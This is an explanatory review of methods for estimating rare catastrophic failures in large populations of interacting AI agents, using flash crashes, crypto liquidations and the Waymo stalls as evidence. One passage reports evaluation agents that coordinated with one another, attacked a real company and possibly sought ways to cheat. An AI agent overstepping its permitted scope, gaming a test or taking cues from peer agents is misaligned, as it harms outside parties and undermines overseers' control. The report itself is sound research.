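# Estimating rare catastrophic outcomes in large populations of interacting AI agents

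## What is being estimated, and why counting failures is not enough

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions over many steps with little human direction. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. In an agent, surrounding software turns that text into actions, such as placing an order or editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent from a one-off prompt by this repeated loop of planning, acting and observing the results. Thousands of copies of one design can run at once, each with its own context.

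A population is all the agents that act in the same environment and can affect one another, whoever runs them and whether or not they exchange messages. Two trading agents whose owners don't know each other belong to one population if a sale by one lowers the price the other reads. Such populations are already large. Robinhood (2026), an American retail brokerage, announced on 29 September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for trading by AI agents, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The tools supply market data as well as placing orders, so the 30 million figure is not a count of trades. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that about 29 million customers were due to get a simpler, built-in version, and asked what would happen if agents began moving into or out of the same asset together.

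That worry is about a population-scale failure, which is a harmful outcome of the whole system that does not appear when someone tests its agents one at a time. Such failures take several forms. In a cascade, one agent's failure or action makes the next agent's more likely. For example, a rumour of a petrol shortage can lead a few drivers to fill up early, their queue persuades others that the rumour is true, and the pumps run dry by evening. In gridlock, agents block one another or a shared resource, so little or nothing gets done. Cars cause it when they enter a crossroads before their exits are clear, and stalled robotaxis have caused a version of it. A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices, usually followed by a quick recovery, like the one in American shares in May 2010. On a smaller scale, one fruit seller halves the price of strawberries near closing time, neighbouring stalls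 undercut each other until a punnet costs pennies, and the old price returns the next morning. The forms overlap, since a flash crash is often a cascade of sales.

### Why testing each agent is not enough

AI systems can contribute to serious harm across a network even when each one works as intended. Developers build and test these systems in isolation, even though the systems will interact in use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes this argument and includes a simple example. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook.

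Hammond and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, extra training on different driving conventions. One learned the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. A separate vision model described traffic scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and the experimenters deliberately chose conflicting conventions, so the result doesn't show how often agents clash in practice. But each model was following the rule it had learned, and the problem came from pairing them, so testing either model alone could not have revealed it.

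Small errors can also accumulate. In another of the survey's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered the same factual questions about them after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost, on average, roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which a tester looking at only one rewrite might well accept.

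In markets, behaviour that is prudent for one agent, such as selling when prices fall, can be ruinous when many share it. When Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put 400 simulated agents that behave this way into an artificial market, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that neither good nor bad behaviour in the parts necessarily carries over to the whole. A group in which agents catch one another's mistakes, for example, could be safer than its members. Tests of individual agents can therefore overstate or understate the group's risk, so a reassuring result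 for one agent is not a cautious estimate for the group.

There are reasons not to overstate the danger. Hammond and colleagues expect plain miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating, because agents with the same goal can tell each other what they are about to do. They do not expect the same improvement among agents whose owners want different things, where greater ability may make matters worse. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, which drew on consultations with industry, also found that organisations still rarely link their agents together on purpose. This limits failures that spread through messages between agents, but does little to limit those that spread because agents respond to the same price or use the same road.

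### What a complete estimate has to name

Most writing on these failures explains how they could happen, and much less of it estimates how likely they are. Reid and colleagues (2025) distinguish a failure mode, the mechanism by which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes the probability of the failure and the severity of its consequences. Even a long list of failure modes therefore lacks the probabilities needed to estimate risk.

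To be checked or acted on, an estimate has to specify the event, population, period and conditions, along with a probability and its uncertainty. As an invented example, suppose 150,000 trading agents built on four language models operate in 2027 with the exchanges' trading pauses in force. The estimate might be a 2% chance, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 10%, that at least one large American share loses more than a fifth of its value within ten minutes at some point that year.

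The event in that sentence is that a measured quantity X, such as loss or the share of agents failing, exceeds an extreme level x. Its probability, P(X > x), is called a tail probability. Raising the threshold from a fifth to a third defines a different event, which cannot be more likely than the original.

The length of the period matters because a small hourly risk accumulates. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each hour, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.9% over a year (8,760 hours) and about 8% over ten years, assuming that the hours are independent and the system stays the same.

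An estimate has to specify the conditions the agents operate under as well as how many there are. Robinhood's built-in agents, for example, ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. If nearly everyone turns it off, 150,000 agents can all sell within seconds, whereas if nearly everyone leaves it on, almost every sale has to wait for a person. The two cases need separate probabilities. An estimate may also assume that some event has already happened. The chance of a collapse given a convincing false headline may be high, but to get the chance of a collapse by that route, one has to multiply by the chance that such a headline appears.

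Some of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of trials, and running more trials reduces it. The rest comes from doubt about whether the trials resemble the real population, and more runs of an unrealistic simulation do not reduce that doubt.

### The price of counting

The obvious way to get the probability is to run the population many times and count the failures. This is crude Monte Carlo: estimating a probability by running many random trials and counting how often the event occurs. Suppose that the event has probability p on each run, and that the n runs are independent. The number of failures then has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n gives an estimate whose average is p and whose standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). What matters for a rare event is how large that error is compared with p itself, so divide by p:

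relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

When p is tiny, 1 − p is close to 1 and the formula simplifies to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which would take about 100 million runs if p is one in a million.

Whether a one-in-a-million failure is worth estimating depends on how often the situation simulated in a run occurs in the real world. If a run represents one stock on one trading day, a market with 5,000 stocks and 250 trading days a year has the equivalent of 1.25 million runs a year, and such a failure would happen about once a year.

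Running 100 million trials may be tedious but feasible for a component on a test bench, but here each trial involves a whole population. Suppose, using invented prices, that 1,000 agents each call their language model 100 times per run, at $0.001 a call. One run costs $100, and 100 million runs cost $10 billion. Accepting a relative error of 50% still requires about four failures, which means 4 million runs and $400 million. A hundredfold fall in model prices would help more, but the original 100 million runs would still cost $100 million, and they would estimate only one probability, at one threshold, under one set of conditions. A population of 1,000 agents is also small. With 150,000 agents at the original price, a single run would cost $15,000.

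Hammond and colleagues likewise judged that simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much. They suggested that smaller models, with extra training in a narrow domain, might stand in for the large ones. Each run would then cost less, but the smaller models might not fail in the same way as the large ones.

Often no runs fail, and the formula for relative error can't be used because there is no estimate of p to put into it. The runs still give an upper bound on p. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three. At that level of confidence, a thousand clean runs rule out failure probabilities above about 0.3%, but not smaller ones.

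At $100 a run, the two calculations give these bills:

| Probability per run | Runs for a 10% relative error | Cost | Clean runs for a 95% upper bound at that level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | $1 million | 300 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | $100 million | 30,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 million | $10 billion | 3 million | $300 million |

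Establishing the bound takes fewer runs than estimating the probability, but it requires that none of those runs fail. A population whose true failure probability was one in a million would get through 3 million runs without a failure only about one time in twenty. A population therefore has a good chance of meeting the one-in-a-million bound only if its true failure probability is well below that.

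The rule of three also requires independent trials. A thousand agents that get through one simulated day without trouble count as a single run, because the event happens to the population as a whole. Anything that links the agents, such as a shared model, operates within that run. Real trading also provides few trials. A full year of 250 trading days without a collapse would put the upper bound at 1.2% a day, a rate at which one would expect three collapses a year. This bound also assumes that the days are independent and that the population stayed the same throughout. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' agents only in May 2026 and had its 150,000 accounts by late September, so a day without a collapse in June was a trial of a different and probably much smaller population.

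Counting failures therefore takes too much computation in simulation and too much time in the real world, and there are five main views on what to do about it. The first is that the few past events can be extrapolated to worse ones. The second is that simulations should be steered towards rare failures and the results corrected for the steering. The third is to test chosen scenarios without first asking how probable each one is. The fourth is to measure how a single model responds and calculate the population's behaviour from that. The fifth is that no reliable probability can be given. Proponents of these views disagree about how strongly agents tend to fail together, whether simulated markets of agents reproduce real crashes, and whether small test populations predict the behaviour of large ones.

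## Flash crashes, stalled robotaxis and agent swarms: the events on record

All five views draw on the same few events, most of which did not involve language models. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, and robotaxis run software built for driving. The events are relevant because many automated systems failed together, even though most were working as designed. How much we can learn from them about AI agents depends on whether the same mechanisms could operate among agents.

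### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and selling them is a quick way to protect a share portfolio against a fall. Within 13 minutes the contract's price fell 5.1%, then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the slump briefly reduced the value of American shares by $1 trillion.

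Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint reconstruction that September. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press article, describes it in detail. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon.

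The fund sold through a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size, for which the fund combined manual and automated selling, had taken five hours.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. This is dangerous because volume can rise without any new buyers who want to keep the contracts. For example, if 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth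 until volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000.

This passing around was most intense just before the price hit bottom. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, fast traders accounted for about 49% of the volume, trading over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing orders to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

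*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every account's trades to show how few contracts intermediaries were willing to hold. The researchers classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders, and this group never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Traders who were building or cutting longer-lasting positions sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000, several times what the intermediaries would hold.

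Arbitrage traders filled much of the gap, but spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, or shares in a fund that tracks the index. Many firms' automated systems then shut themselves down, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe unknown to them. One firm's withdrawal would have made little difference, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had no real buyers. Orders to sell those shares met token bids that dealers had never expected to honour. The large consulting company Accenture briefly traded at one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

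The E-mini had already stopped falling. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where it trades, halted trading for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when a chain of automatic orders would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during a halt, and an auction then sets the reopening price. After this halt, buyers came back and the price began to recover.

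The fund's program kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, so it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in under six minutes, while the price was rising. The program was following the same rule and selling faster than before, but it did not stop the recovery once buyers had returned. An estimate of the chance that a large automated sale causes a crash therefore has to specify how many buyers are in the market at the time.

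### The dispute over the cause

The regulators treated the fund's sale as the main trigger. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he issued as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit", and pointed to bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before the sale. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the fund had made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. But that figure is a share of all trading, including contracts that fast traders were passing among themselves. The fund's 35,000 contracts were about 44% of the 80,000 that longer-term sellers sold over the 13 minutes, which is a better measure of the pressure on buyers.

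Many commentators blamed the high-frequency traders. In a 2014 revision of their first draft (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that these firms "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by taking the last available bids ahead of slower traders. In the published version, they made the narrower statistical claim that the relationship between the fast traders' holdings and prices did not change significantly while prices were falling. If so, someone watching these firms on the three previous days would have seen much the same behaviour without a crash. The slower market makers did change their behaviour.

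In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that does not establish that his orders caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the orders millisecond by millisecond and judged it highly unlikely that his had caused it. His orders were far from the current price, and orders at that distance had little or no relationship to later price movements. The data did fit the regulators' account of a large sale in a strained market. But Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to distant orders, because outsiders have no access to those programs.

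They also questioned what had ended the crash. Reports of trades in the index-tracking fund had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing stale prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label those trades as late, and prices immediately began to recover. The five-second halt had come shortly before, so the halt, the labels or both may have caused the recovery. The answer affects any estimate for today's markets because it determines how much protection to expect from a trading halt. From June 2010, regulators phased in more halts, which stop trading for five minutes in individual shares whose price has moved 10% within five minutes, so the same sale would now fall under different rules.

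Aldrich and colleagues compared the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages in similarly tense conditions. Prices followed a similar path over the same hour of the afternoon, but without the plunge. Tense conditions and heavy message traffic were therefore not enough to cause a crash. With only one crash of this size to study, nobody can say how often the same kind of sale in the same conditions would cause another. Smaller flash crashes are far more common, and researchers have tried to recreate the large one in simulation, but both kinds of evidence have their own problems.

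### A single firm's error and a chain of forced sales

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. It had failed to install new software on one of its servers, and old code on that server sent out many unwanted orders. The case is poor evidence about population-scale failure because the fault lay within one firm, and testing that firm's own systems could have exposed it.

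The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 is much better evidence. Traders in these markets often make bets many times larger than the money they put up. Suppose someone puts up $10 to control $100 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the $10, so the exchange automatically closes the position before the price falls that far, which is called a liquidation. The forced sale pushes the price down slightly, which may trigger another liquidation, and so on.

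On 10 October President Donald Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Crypto prices fell, and a cascade of liquidations followed. CoinGlass, which collects data from crypto exchanges, counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, belonging to about 1.6 million traders. The $19 billion is the full size of the bets, so the traders' own stakes were smaller. The selling eased once the most leveraged positions had been liquidated and buyers returned. Some exchanges also closed winning bets on the other side of the market, which spared them further forced sales.

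This could happen without any trader panicking or copying anyone else, because the exchanges applied similar rules to all their customers and each forced sale moved the price on which everyone else's position depended. An AI agent managing such a position would have faced the same rules, however well it reasoned.

### Stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

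Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number at about 5 p.m., and replies slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or recalling them to their depots.

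Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the system had worked during smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and blamed an "operational management failure". In a test of one car at one dark signal, the car would probably have stopped, sent a request, received a quick answer and driven on.

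The same car behavior can overwhelm remote operators in a larger fleet. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 cars each meet 10 dark signals an hour and ask for help at 5% of them, making 500 requests an hour. If each request takes two minutes, one operator clears 30 an hour and ten clear 300, so the queue initially grows by 200 an hour. A fleet of 50 cars would make only 25 requests an hour, which one operator could handle.

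The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car reaches no new signals. It levels off when about 400 cars are stuck, since the 600 still moving then make 300 requests an hour, exactly what the operators can clear. By that point each new request waits about 80 minutes. The outcome also depends sharply on how often cars ask for help:

| Share of dark signals at which a car asks for help | Requests an hour with all 1,000 cars moving | Cars eventually stuck in the queue |
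|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | few or none |
| 3% | 300 | on the edge |
| 4% | 400 | about 250 |
| 5% | 500 | about 400 |

The problem in this example depends on staffing as well as fleet size. The large fleet has one operator for every 100 cars, while the small one has one for every 50. With 20 operators, the large fleet could clear 600 requests an hour, and no lasting queue would form. Stuck cars could also make matters worse by blocking the cars behind them, an effect the calculation leaves out.

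Applying this calculation to the real event would require Waymo's ratio of operators to cars. City supervisors asked for that ratio at a hearing on 2 March 2026, and the company declined to give it, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Even the number of stalled cars is uncertain. SFCTA's summary of the hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the Waymo data that city officials cited there showed nearly 1,600 *stoppages* of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A car that stopped at four junctions would be counted four times, so far fewer cars may have stalled. The count of stoppages is more reliable because it comes from the operator's data and has a clear definition.

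The ratio of 1,600 stoppages to 7,000 crossings, about 23%, is also not a reliable estimate of a car's chance of stalling at each dark signal. A car may stop because the one in front has stopped, and one that stalls at a signal may later cross it and be counted in both figures. The rate also changed during the day. Before 5 p.m. requests for help were likely to get a prompt reply, but afterwards the wait depended on how many other cars needed help.

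The consequences are better documented. Waymo cars had to be retrieved by hand at least 63 times, and they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the overload slowed down the people trying to clear the stalled cars. Two months earlier, a Waymo representative had told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

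Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power outage, so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for help. This should prevent the same queue of requests from forming, but because every car acts on the same message, a mistaken one could cause them all to make the same error at once. An estimate based on the December stoppages would not account for either change.

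Robotaxis have stalled in groups elsewhere and for other reasons. Cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. In San Francisco, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Some idled until their batteries ran out and then blocked the road for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). The crowd started the jam, but the cars made it worse because more of them lost power the longer they waited, and each dead car left less room for the rest. Tow trucks had to remove some of them. The city's mayor then asked the state for tougher robotaxi rules during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

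### Agents that followed their peers

Only one of these events involved language-model agents. In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated in unintended ways and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that an agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that the strength of this influence is unclear, because the agents that found the others' messages may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

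The evidence for imitation is strongest in that case, though even there it may have reinforced a tendency the agents already shared. Shared resources are a more common link: the supply of buyers in 2010, the price of bitcoin, Waymo's remote staff and the streets. Shared rules also recur, in the exchanges' liquidations and the robotaxis' requests for help, and they did the most damage when they made many systems draw on the same limited resource at once. The rules need not be identical. In the 2010 crash, the fund's program and the fast traders' programs followed different rules but still reinforced each other through trading volume. Giving agents different designs would therefore not be enough to prevent such a failure if they still depended on the same buyers, staff or roads.

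## The view that past events can be extrapolated

Large failures are rare, but small ones may be common enough to measure. Seismologists can estimate how often a region will have an earthquake larger than any on record, because small earthquakes are frequent and the number of earthquakes falls in a regular way as size increases. Supporters of extrapolation think the same method should work for automated systems. They think small failures share causes with large ones, so a curve fitted to the small ones should also estimate how often failures worse than any so far will occur.

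The regularity is often a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same factor. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports that large power-cut events roughly follow one. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to cyber-insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Cyber catastrophes resemble failures among agents because one flaw, such as a faulty software update, can hit thousands of firms that depend on the same product. The claims included more than 150 small incidents with several victims each, plus four catastrophes that cost about $1 billion or more. A single power law was a plausible fit to all of them, with each tenfold increase in size making an event about 5.5 times rarer. Extrapolating it gives an event costing about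 $200 billion, 100 times the size of the largest in the data, every 206 years on average.

The estimates behind that average vary very widely. When Henderson and colleagues refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of their data, the waiting time had a standard deviation of 621 years. Two other curves, on which huge events are much rarer, fitted slightly but not significantly better. The researchers kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. The power law also implies an event ten times the size of the largest about every 28 years, whereas a longer historical list contains nine in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues note that most of the losses on that list date from before 2005. That may well explain the gap, but it also means the frequency of catastrophes changed within one generation.

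### Peaks over threshold

Extreme-value theory is the mathematics of how the largest observations behave, and its usual tool for extrapolation is a method called peaks over threshold. Suppose that X is the largest ten-minute fall in a share index each day, in percentage points. An analyst first picks a high threshold u, say 2 points, and finds the fraction of days on which X exceeds it. The next step is to fit a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which X passed the threshold on those days. Multiplying the two parts gives the probability of passing some much higher level x:

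P(X > x) = z(1 + k(x − u)/s)^(−1/k)

Here z is the probability that X exceeds u, and the factor after z is the probability that X exceeds x given that it exceeds u. The scale s, in the same units as X, sets the general size of the excesses. The shape k sets how slowly the tail thins out. If k is positive, the far tail follows a power law. As k approaches zero, the factor after z becomes e^(−(x−u)/s), which shrinks much faster. If k is negative, X has a maximum. A theorem justifies using this form. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to it, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, so the analyst doesn't need a model of how the market works.

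If z = 0.01, s = 1 and x = 22, then x − u = 20. With k = 0.2, the answer is 0.01 × 5⁻⁵, or about 3.2 in a million. With k = 0.5, it is 0.01 × 11⁻², or about 83 in a million, which is about 26 times as high.

| k | Median excess over the threshold | Chance per day of a fall above 22 points | Average wait, at 250 trading days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 points | 2 in 100 billion | about 200 million years |
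| 0.2 | 0.74 points | 3 in a million | about 1,250 years |
| 0.5 | 0.83 points | 8 in 100,000 | about 48 years |

The typical excess is almost the same in all three rows, so only the few largest falls in the data help distinguish the curves. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of k as about (1 + k)/√n, where n is the number of excesses. Forty years of trading would supply 100 excesses at this threshold. If the fitted k were 0.35, its 95% interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.61. Even with s known exactly, the daily chance of a 22-point fall could then be anywhere from about 1 in 9 million to 1 in 7,000. A lower threshold supplies more excesses, but the tail formula may not hold there. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this trade-off.

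Zhou applied the method to toxicity scores for text from four language models and ran into three false alarms. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier, but the difference almost disappeared with 30,000 prompts. In the second, two models compared at five thresholds seemed to differ at only one. In the third, which matters most here, k came out around 1 because the scores could not exceed 1 and clustered near that limit. Rescaling the scores to remove the limit lowered k to zero or slightly below. The share of agents that fail at once also has a limit, 100%, so a careless fit to it could produce the same error.

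### Thousands of very small crashes

Share price data contain far more small failures than insurance claims do. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; journal version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or about twelve per trading day, and upward spikes were about as common as crashes. A later article, *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, also gives a rate of about a dozen a day.

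Johnson and colleagues found that a power law fitted the sizes of events lasting longer than about a second well, but fitted poorly once they included shorter ones. People need roughly a second to notice something and react, so the researchers proposed that machines alone set prices at shorter timescales. In their model, traders choose among a limited number of strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders act alike by chance, and price swings grow with the square root of the number of traders. If fast programs share a few simple strategies, many act alike by chance, and the swings grow in direct proportion to the number of traders. Going from 100 traders to 10,000 then multiplies the swings by 100 instead of 10.

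Other researchers dispute this explanation. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 such events from four volatile months and attributed about 68% to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order can run through all the offers queued at one exchange even if better prices remain further down the queue at another. Golub and colleagues blamed market rules, which protect only the best price at each exchange. A large buy order can sweep through a queue just as a sell order can, which answers Johnson and colleagues' argument that a faulty rule about crashes would not produce equally many spikes. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of events.

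This partly supports the case for extrapolation, because the flash crash of 2010 also involved a large sale in a market short of buyers. But a small event affects only one share and is over in 1.5 seconds, whereas in 2010 trading programs kept triggering one another's trades for minutes and the fall spread across the market. Counting small events helps estimate how often a large order meets too few buyers, but is much less useful for estimating how often a cascade follows.

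The events also come in clusters. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports 1,461 of them among 100 heavily traded shares in 2021, including 444 in American Airlines on a single day. The error formula for k assumes that the excesses are independent, but those 444 are closer to one observation than to 444 separate ones.

### When the largest events have causes of their own

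The physicist Didier Sornette has long argued that the largest events often belong to a separate class. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) calls them dragon-kings and includes falls in financial markets among his examples. If he is right, even a model that fits the small events perfectly gives the wrong probability for the large ones.

*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes a simulation that shows how this can happen. Blocks joined by springs stick and slip as they slide over a rough surface. With soft springs, the sizes of the slips follow a power law. With stiff springs, one slipping block drags its neighbours along, and the whole system slips far more often than the power law for smaller slips predicts. In a population of agents, stiffness corresponds to how strongly each agent's actions affect the others. Moving thousands of agents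 onto one model, or having them all watch the same price, could therefore make total failure much more likely without changing the everyday failures much.

In reply to the pessimistic reading, Sornette argues that such events should be easier to foresee, because the build-up leaves traces. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he reports that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. Turning warnings into probabilities would also require knowing how many were false alarms and how many crashes came without a warning. Sornette and Ouillon acknowledge that scarce data makes the field difficult. Two or three points above a fitted line could be a separate class of events or the result of chance.

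### Tipping points and their warning signs

A system can also give no sign of trouble in its losses until it crosses a threshold. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a loss Y that stays at zero while some control parameter α is below a critical value α_c, and jumps once α passes it. The tail probability is then

P(Y > y) = P(α > α_c + η(y))

where η(y) is how far past the critical value α must go to cause a loss of y. If any crossing at all brings the full disaster, η(y) is zero and the chance of disaster equals the chance of crossing. Before the first crossing every recorded loss is zero, which leaves nothing to fit a curve to. The invented robotaxi fleet in the previous section behaves much like this: years of queue records from cars that ask for help at 2% of dark signals would not reveal the jam that forms at 5%.

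Perrier proposes monitoring α instead of waiting for losses. A fleet operator could log requests for help alongside the number its staff can handle, and estimate how often requests might exceed that capacity. This requires knowing which quantity matters and its critical value. Perrier leaves both open for AI systems, and the paper is purely theoretical, with no data.

Slower recovery can be a sign that a tipping point is near, even when nobody knows exactly where it is. In the robotaxi example, staff can clear a backlog of 50 requests in about half an hour if cars ask for help at 2% of signals, but need about three hours at 2.9%, just below the critical 3%. Slow recovery also raises autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements. If a fraction a of a disturbance survives from one day to the next, half of it is gone after ln(0.5)/ln(a) days, which is about a week for a =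 0.9 and ten weeks for a = 0.99.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for this signal in a simulated community of agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agents worked in shared factories, could attack one another or give one another resources, and left the population when their own resources ran out. In each experimental condition, the researchers prompted about half of the agents to disregard one human value. They estimated the gap between the community's stable size and the smaller size below which it tended to collapse, and measured autocorrelation in the runs that had not collapsed. The half-lives below were calculated by applying the formula to their figures.

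| Value removed | Margin above the collapse point (agents) | Day-to-day autocorrelation | Implied half-life of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 days |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 days |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 days |

The autocorrelation rises as the margin shrinks, as the theory predicts. But both measures come from the same set of simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment also compared separate communities rather than following one towards collapse, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues caution that the thresholds for collapse depend on the language model. A sudden shock, like the tariff announcement that set off the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, can also push a system past its tipping point without any gradual approach to detect.

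### A record of agents no longer in use

Developers replace language models every few months, so a record of past failures mostly describes agents no longer in use. The best reply to this objection is that the causes of failure may lie in the environment, which changes more slowly. Henrichs and colleagues compared very small crashes in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021, a period in which programs took over almost all share trading. The crashes looked much alike in all three periods. In 2014 and 2021, the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen beforehand, a sign that offers to trade were running short. They concluded that a brief shortage of offers matters more than whether the traders are people or machines.

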